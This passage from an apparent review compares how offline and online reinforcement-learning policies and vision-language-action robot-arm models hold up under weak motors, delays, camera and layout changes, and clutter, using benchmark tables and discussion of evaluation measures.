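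The base learner may also limit the offline gains. IQL learns its policy by *advantage-weighted regression*, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* finds that, in a large maze task with little data, this rule failed to make full use of the value estimates. A rule that follows the critic's gradient while staying close to the data kept improving as the estimates improved. All five offline methods with a matching base learner extend IQL. If they keep its policy rule, better value estimates can change which recorded actions the policy favours, but can't easily produce the stronger actions needed to compensate for a weak motor. Adding FWM's generated futures to TD3+BC, which follows the critic's gradient, would test this.

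Conservative training keeps a policy close to its data, a constraint that Ayabe and colleagues blamed in 2025 for poor compensation. This constraint should matter more as motors get weaker. If the recorded command is 0.6 and the motors are at 90% of normal strength, the policy must command 0.67 to get the same effect, which may well be within the spread of the data. With motors at 60%, it must command 1.0, the maximum, and it can't fully compensate for any recorded command above 0.6. If conservative training is what limits the offline methods, their gains should be close to the online gains at the mildest level and fall behind as severity increases. At the most severe level, the limit on commands would hold back the online methods too.

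A direct test of coverage would train IQL and its robust extensions on several datasets of equal size, from narrow to broad, and evaluate them all on the same grid. Chen and colleagues used one dataset per task. Without such a test, limited coverage plausibly explains the low offline scores, but it has not been shown to cause the small offline gains.

### Methods tested outside their intended use

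Chen and colleagues also tested offline and online hopper policies on the same set of narrower perturbations, with separate tests for errors in readings, errors in commands, changed physics and delay. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed physics, as its training would suggest, and also under delay, which it had never experienced, while ATLA-SA did best with errors in readings, its intended use, and with errors in commands. No single offline method did best on all the tests.

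The motion each kind of training produces helps explain the online results. ATLA-SA trained with false readings, which lead to wrong commands, so it had in effect trained with disturbed commands as well. DR-SAC's training with stronger and weaker motors may have produced a gait more tolerant of mistimed torques. An engineer therefore can't choose a method by its intended use alone, and the task matters too. Methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the legged robots, while methods that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better on the U-shaped maze and racing car tasks.

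### Late commands

When a command takes effect two steps late, the hopper's motors act on its posture from 16 milliseconds earlier. A torso tipping at 3 radians per second moves another 0.048 radians in that time, about a quarter of the tilt that ends the episode. The correction also continues for two steps after the torso has recovered, so it tends to overshoot. A torque meant for the end of the flight phase may arrive after the foot has landed.

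Ayabe and colleagues predicted that motor lag could make an offline-trained policy fail badly on real hardware, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues delayed the hopper's commands by one or two steps, a range taken from the humanoid control system OmniH2O. They tested RORL, their strongest robust offline method, and ATLA-SA, their strongest online one. The delay reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to falls. The car that GS and colleagues tested lost only a fifth of its reward when its commands were five steps late, probably because a car doesn't have to balance.

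A hopper policy can learn to cope with delay, but neither training with delays nor using a method designed for them guarantees it. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) trained policies online with random delays from a dataset recorded in an office. Ordinary SAC reached a best return of only 337 on the hopper. Three methods designed for delay, BPQL, VDPO and ACDA, reached between 3,176 and 3,393, or roughly 98 to 105 on the D4RL scale. Another such method, DCAC, reached only 39.

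Offline learners can prepare for delayed readings in a way that they can't for a weak motor, because a delay doesn't change the robot's physics. An engineer can pair each action in an ordinary recording with an earlier reading and the commands given since, so that the policy can learn to work out the robot's present state from old information. This is an imperfect substitute for practice with the delay, because the behaviour policy made the recording without one and so may not have visited the states that a delayed robot reaches.

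*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model to predict the current state and has the policy act on the prediction. It also reports results for two simpler methods, Aug-BC and Aug-CQL. The "Aug" prefix presumably means they add recent commands to the delayed reading, a common remedy. The table shows these two methods' normalised scores with D4RL's medium data when readings arrived 4, 8 or 16 steps late.

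| Robot and length of a step | Method | 4 steps late | 8 steps late | 16 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 8 ms | Aug-BC | 65.3 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| | Aug-CQL | 67.7 | 66.2 | 21.1 |
| Walker2d, 8 ms | Aug-BC | 66.1 | 51.6 | 14.0 |
| | Aug-CQL | 75.8 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 50 ms | Aug-BC | 23.1 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| | Aug-CQL | 24.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

With readings four steps (32 milliseconds) late, both methods scored 65 or more on the hopper, about what standard offline methods score on the same data without delay. Chen and colleagues' policies, which were unprepared for delay, lost most of their score when the delay was at most half as long. Their experiment delayed commands rather than readings, but the two delays have much the same effect on a policy that reacts to its readings. Limited data coverage therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle to handling delay than to handling changed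 physics.

Delays counted in time steps can't be compared between robots unless the duration of each robot's steps is known. HalfCheetah appears to be the most sensitive robot in the table, but its steps are much longer. Four of them last 200 milliseconds, while 16 hopper steps last 128 milliseconds.

### Several changes at once

A real robot may have late commands, worn motors and a slippery floor at once. Chen and colleagues used the OmniH2O ranges to build a combined test for the hopper. They varied the masses of its body parts, friction from 0.38 to 1.06 times nominal, and motor strength from 0.84 to 1.14 times nominal. They also pushed the torso, added random errors to the torques and delayed the commands. A second test used Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal.

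Changed physics lowered scores more than any other single source of perturbation on both robots. Delay had the second-largest effect on the hopper. On the arm, moving the goal 25 centimetres diagonally, the only change to the task itself, lowered the score by about a quarter. The combined changes lowered scores more than any one source did, and both RORL and ATLA-SA fell below half of their nominal scores. The hopper's score must have fallen further than that, since delay alone removed about two-thirds of it.

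The ranking of sources depends on how the tests group them. The hopper's physics condition appears to combine changes in friction, mass and motor strength with the pushes, while the delay condition contains only the delay. Delay could therefore harm performance more than any single physical change. A test that removed one change at a time from the full combination would show which one an engineer should fix first.

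The arm's physical changes are also extreme. Its link masses range from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, and its joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. Chen and colleagues sample both on a logarithmic scale, so only about 20% of the mass multipliers and 12% of the damping multipliers fall between half and double the nominal value. A large drop in performance under these conditions is not surprising, and it gives little idea of how ordinary wear would affect the policy.

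### High scores and unsafe episodes

The main comparison uses only average returns, which can hide rare failures. The average return over the worst tenth of the 110 settings, or 11 settings, could be calculated from the existing results. A similar average over the worst episodes would need many more than 20 episodes per policy.

Chen and colleagues measured safety separately in further tests of online policies, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and on an arm that opens a drawer. They trained each method with three seeds and ran 128 episodes per condition. For the humanoid, they measured how often it stayed upright for 20 seconds when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance scores kept it upright in only about a quarter of these episodes.

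On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR-PPO, which also limits unsafe behaviour during training, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. An episode counted as safe if the arm's total penalty for straining its joint limits stayed within a fixed threshold. SPiDR-PPO was safe in 84% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomisation was safe in none.

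## Robot arms that learn from demonstrations and camera images

A robot arm that clears a table has to work out from camera images where the bowl is, whereas the simulated hopper receives exact readings of its posture. Many recent arm controllers are *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and sometimes on data from other robots, then train it on demonstrations of the tasks they need.

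Training robot arms on demonstrations and camera images is behaviour cloning on a large scale, so it carries the same risk that small copying errors build up. The policy may also come to depend on the particular cameras and lighting used in the demonstrations.

### Seven changes to a standard test

Tests of these arms usually record only whether each episode succeeded, so the success rate replaces the average return. The most common simulated benchmark, LIBERO, has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Several models succeed in more than 95% of its episodes. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks.

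In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO scenes in seven ways and tested ten existing models, none of which had trained on the changed scenes. The losses below are in percentage points of success rate, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

| What changes | How | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees | 62 | 19 and 91 |
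| Starting pose | joint angles shifted by 0.1 to 0.5, apparently in radians | 60 | 45 and 88 |
| Image quality | blur and other distortions | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Layout | extra objects, or the target object moved | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Instruction | reworded by a language model | 25 | 14 and 50 |
| Background | new textures on walls and surfaces | 23 | 3 and 65 |

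Four of the ten models are versions of one design, OpenVLA, so it strongly affects the averages. Some of the camera changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest. A knock might turn a real camera by a few degrees, but the test also moves the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene.

Success rates vary partly because the models use different cameras. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, uses a fixed camera and another on the arm's wrist. With a changed camera view, it succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, compared with 16.8% for a version that has only the fixed camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist camera still gave OpenVLA-OFT a familiar view. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the fixed camera for three models, which still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes but almost always failed when both cameras were black. The wrist camera gave no such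 advantage when the arm started in a new pose, because that moves the wrist camera too. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT scored 37.2% and the version without a wrist camera scored 43.7%.

Of the two kinds of layout change, adding unfamiliar objects made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object caused large drops in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the objects were.

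### Robust to wording, or indifferent to it

Fei and colleagues tested whether the fairly small loss under reworded instructions reflected real robustness by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

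A policy that makes little use of its instructions will lose little performance when their wording changes. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points when the instructions changed and did worse on long tasks without them, so Fei and colleagues' claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for this model.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Suppose one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 60%. If their effects multiplied, 48% would remain under both. The success rates in the experiments were lower than this calculation gives, so testing one change at a time overestimates performance when several things in a scene differ.

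### Similar totals from different training

The full LIBERO-Plus benchmark contains 10,030 altered versions of the 40 LIBERO tasks. Fei and colleagues recorded more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. The model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

In 2026 other models reached similar totals without such preparation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed*, a framework for comparing robot models. ABot-M0 is a VLA model that also uses a separate network to extract the scene's geometry. After training on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, it succeeded in 96.75% of standard episodes and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus variants.

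In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed how a policy represents movement. Reaches for a handle from the left and from the right differ in fixed room coordinates but look alike in coordinates that turn with the task. Their method, MCF-Proto, predicts a rotation at each step, builds the movement in the rotated coordinates from a small set of shared components, and converts it back to room coordinates.

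The table compares these models with π0.5, a widely used VLA model that Higham and colleagues tested. The π0.5 scores pool their results from the four suites. The totals for MCF-Proto and π0.5 weight each type of change by its number of variants.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with extra training | ABot-M0 | MCF-Proto | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scenes in training? | no | yes | no | apparently not | apparently not |
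| Standard LIBERO | 97.6 | – | 96.8 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 79.6 |
| Image quality | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 88.4 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 85.2 |

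OpenVLA-OFT with extra training and ABot-M0 have almost the same total score but different weaknesses. The first copes well with a moved camera but fails in 70% of episodes with a new starting pose. ABot-M0 fails in 34% of episodes with a moved camera and 39% with a new starting pose. The first is therefore the better choice if the camera often gets knocked, and ABot-M0 is better if the arm starts each job in a different position.

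The extra training raised success by 37 points when the camera moved but by only 9 when the starting pose changed. Moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement, so the policy mainly has to learn to recognise the same scene from another angle. A new starting pose also changes the correct movement, which may be harder to learn from the same number of demonstrations.

Robot arm policies have improved substantially since 2025. Fei and colleagues found that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in only 6.0% of episodes with a new starting pose. Their warning that success can fall below 30% no longer applies to the strongest current models, although camera changes still lower π0.5's success rate by about 29 percentage points.

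It is harder to tell which changes a VLA model was prepared for than it is for a hopper policy trained on one dataset. Even if π0.5 never trained on altered LIBERO scenes, its earlier training may have included many camera angles and arm positions. Designers can also prepare a model for a test without training on it. According to Higham and colleagues, the developers of VLANeXt, another 2026 model, tried many designs and chose the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus. Its published success rate of 83.9% is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle changes outside that benchmark. The version that Higham and colleagues tested has a success rate of about 76% when its results are pooled as in the table.

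Ma and colleagues report that on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the ABot-M0 design succeeded in 85.9% of episodes in clean scenes and 85.1% in randomised ones. Its training data for this test included randomised scenes, so the small drop doesn't show that it could handle them after training on clean scenes alone.

### When objects move further

Success rates fall further on *LIBERO-PRO*, a separate set of changes to LIBERO. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 92.3% of standard LIBERO episodes and an average of 59.5% of LIBERO-PRO episodes.

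| Change in LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | π0.5 with future prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Object appearance | 72.3% | 77.6% |
| Environment | 49.5% | 58.8% |
| Object position | 48.8% | 60.9% |
| Task | 40.8% | 46.0% |

π0.5 thus succeeded in 87.5% of episodes with layout changes in LIBERO-Plus but in only 48.8% with position changes in LIBERO-PRO. The two tests used separately trained versions of the model, and many of the LIBERO-Plus changes only add objects, so the gap doesn't come entirely from how far the objects moved. But a good score for "layout" on one benchmark clearly doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

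The last column shows a way to reduce the loss without training on altered scenes. During training, the policy also learned to predict how each patch of the main camera image would change over the next few moments. When Kim and colleagues paired the images with futures from the wrong scenes, success with moved objects fell to 42.8%, so the benefit depends on what the policy learns to predict, not just on having an extra training objective.

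A third benchmark, Colosseum V2 (May 2026), changes the robot's actions as well as the images and instructions. Higham and colleagues note that it too measures the effect of these changes only by success rate.

### The tail of a success rate

Success rates make the tail measures used for hoppers much less informative. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a share q of episodes fail, the mean of the worst fraction α is

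CVaR_α = max(0, 1 − q/α)

ABot-M0 fails in 3.25% of standard LIBERO episodes. Those failures make up 32.5% of the worst tenth of episodes, so its 0.1-CVaR (the average success rate over that tenth) is 0.675. On LIBERO-Plus it fails in 19.97% of episodes, so the worst tenth consists entirely of failures and the 0.1-CVaR is 0.

The original OpenVLA, which fails in 84% of LIBERO-Plus episodes, also has a 0.1-CVaR of 0. As with the hopper's falls, the measure stops changing once the failure rate passes 10%, so a fairly good policy can get the same score as a hopeless one. Below 10%, the measure adds no information beyond the failure rate. An arm that nearly finishes its task also scores the same as one that never moves, whereas a hopper's return at least differs between an early fall and a late one.

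The variation in scores across conditions is more useful here than the 0.1-CVaR, which is 0 for all three policies. The lowest score among the seven types of change is 30.3% for OpenVLA-OFT with extra training, 60.8% for ABot-M0 and 68.8% for π0.5. Comparing scores across conditions also shows which conditions to avoid.

Even the scores by type can hide difficult conditions, since "camera" covers both a slight turn and a completely different viewpoint. Ma and colleagues ran each of the 10,030 variants once, so a success rate of 80% could mean that every variant has an 80% chance of success, or that the policy always succeeds on 80% of them and always fails on the rest. In the second case, an engineer could identify the bad conditions and keep the robot out of them. Running every variant again would distinguish the two cases, because the second result would match the first for about 68% of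 variants if each had an 80% chance of success, and for all of them if the policy always succeeded or always failed on each one.

### Clutter and collisions

An arm can also complete its task but knock over a bottle on the way. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts such accidents. The benchmark has 80 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. In the cluttered scenes, 6 to 15 extra objects stand where the arms would normally move.

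Li and colleagues count a collision if the robot moves a non-target object by more than 1 centimetre, tilts one by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or makes sustained contact with furniture at a force above 10 newtons. Their *hard success rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. All three models in the table were trained on both clean and cluttered scenes.

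| Model and scene | Success | Collision | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, clean | 70% | 12% | 66% |
| π0.5, cluttered | 61% | 32% | 48% |
| π0, clean | 60% | 15% | 56% |
| π0, cluttered | 47% | 45% | 33% |
| X-VLA, clean | 50% | 9% | 47% |
| X-VLA, cluttered | 40% | 39% | 28% |

Clutter lowered π0.5's success rate by 9 percentage points and raised its collision rate by 20. About 21% of its successes in cluttered scenes involved a collision, compared with about 6% in clean scenes. Six extra objects were enough to cause most of these changes, and adding more made little difference.

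Li and colleagues suggest that competence and safety go together, because π0.5 had both the most successes and the fewest collisions in clutter. The other two models don't fit this pattern, since π0 both succeeded and collided more often than X-VLA.

To measure how much the cluttered demonstrations had helped, the researchers trained π0.5 on three sets of 8,000 demonstrations and tested it on 12 of the tasks.

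| Training scenes | Success in clean scenes | Success in clutter | Success in clutter without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| All cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| Half of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |

The first row comes closest to testing an unprepared policy. The success rate of the model trained only on clean scenes fell by two thirds in clutter. The model trained only in clutter did well in clean scenes, even though its training included none, because it had learned to avoid obstacles and could still perform the task without them. Replacing half of the clean demonstrations with cluttered ones doubled the success rate in clutter, with no apparent drop in clean scenes.

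Other changes did much less harm. Reworded instructions lowered success by 6 to 8 points, and new objects and textures made almost no difference. Success rose by 3 or 4 points under visual changes, possibly by chance. The visual changes in *RoboPRO* are limited to lighting, mild blur and shifts of up to five pixels. It never moves the camera to a new viewpoint, the change that did the most damage in LIBERO-Plus. This may explain why images mattered more than instructions in LIBERO-Plus but not in *RoboPRO*.

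The results for reworded instructions also differ less than the rankings suggest. Rewording lowered the scores of the LIBERO-Plus models by 25 points on average, a larger drop than in *RoboPRO*, whose models had trained with 20 phrasings of each instruction. Rewording ranks higher in *RoboPRO* mainly because the visual changes there were so mild.

### The same success rate with rougher movements

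For each successful episode, Higham and colleagues measured the duration, the length of the arm's path, the total opening and closing of the gripper, and the *jerk*, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. High jerk puts more stress on the machine. They then compared the successful LIBERO-Plus episodes with successful episodes of the same tasks in the original scenes.

On the Spatial suite with a changed camera view, π0.5 and VLANeXt had almost the same success rate, but the movements in their successful runs changed by very different amounts.

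| Measure, with a changed camera view | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in mean jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

In one of π0.5's successful episodes, the arm dropped a bowl and had to pick it up again. The success rate does not distinguish this from a clean grasp. Repeated attempts like this would explain why episodes became longer and the gripper moved more, although Higham and colleagues did not count drops directly.

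π0.5 also became less consistent. Its typical variation in duration between successful episodes rose by 142% on this suite, compared with 58% for VLANeXt. For someone working next to the robot, or a production line that allows a fixed time for each step, the difference could matter as much as a few points of success.

Across all the models, suites and changes, larger drops in success tended to accompany larger changes in movement, with moderate rank correlations of 0.52 for duration and 0.56 for gripper movement. The success rate is therefore only a rough guide to changes in movement and can't replace measuring them.

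These measures need careful interpretation because they leave out failed episodes. If one policy often recovers from a bad grasp and another always fails after one, the first will have more successes, but some will be slow and clumsy. Its average successful movement will therefore look worse. This could explain some of the results on the Long suite, where π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under four kinds of change but its jerk increased more. It can't explain the comparison in the table, where the success rates are nearly equal and a clumsy success for one model corresponds to a cleaner success for the other.

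Each percentage is also relative to that model's own usual movement, so an increase of 24% doesn't show that π0.5 moved more roughly than VLANeXt, which might have had higher jerk from the start.

### Blur, gravity and a physical arm

Physical changes may harm a camera-guided arm less than they harmed the hopper. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 to insert a battery into a computer mouse and varied eight factors in simulation. At the harshest level, the policy kept 0.95 of its nominal score under changed gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. Arms of this kind usually have a separate controller, which the hopper lacks, that pushes harder when a joint sags below its commanded position. This would explain why changed gravity did little harm.

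The size of a visual change also does not reliably predict its effect on performance. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the strongest blur altered the image by only 13%, but it removed the fine detail that the arm needs to line up a battery with its slot. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but left edges visible, and performance barely fell. The much milder blur in *RoboPRO* did not reduce performance.

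The score in this test appears to measure how closely the arm follows a recorded demonstration, not whether it inserts the battery. If so, a score of 0.33 does not mean that the arm succeeded a third as often, because it could insert the battery by a different route, or follow the recording closely and still miss the slot by a few millimetres.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but Kim and colleagues also tested five versions of π0.5 on a physical robot. They trained all five on the same 398 demonstrations of three tasks. One was the plain version, and the other four predicted the future, either at the image patches or through separate internal units. In 420 blind trials, they compared the versions under the training conditions, with a blurred camera, and with a pot in a new place.

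All four predicting versions succeeded more often than the plain one under blur. The version that predicted changes at the image patches had the highest success rate across the two altered conditions combined and improved most when the pot was moved. It also led in simulation, but these results are weak evidence because each version had only 84 trials, or about 28 per condition if they were evenly divided. With 28 trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

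Besides changing the position, the pot test required the robot to grasp a small, shiny knob on the lid in a way that was rare in the demonstrations. One of the versions with separate units had beaten the plain version by 6 points when objects moved in simulation, but the two did about equally well with the real pot.
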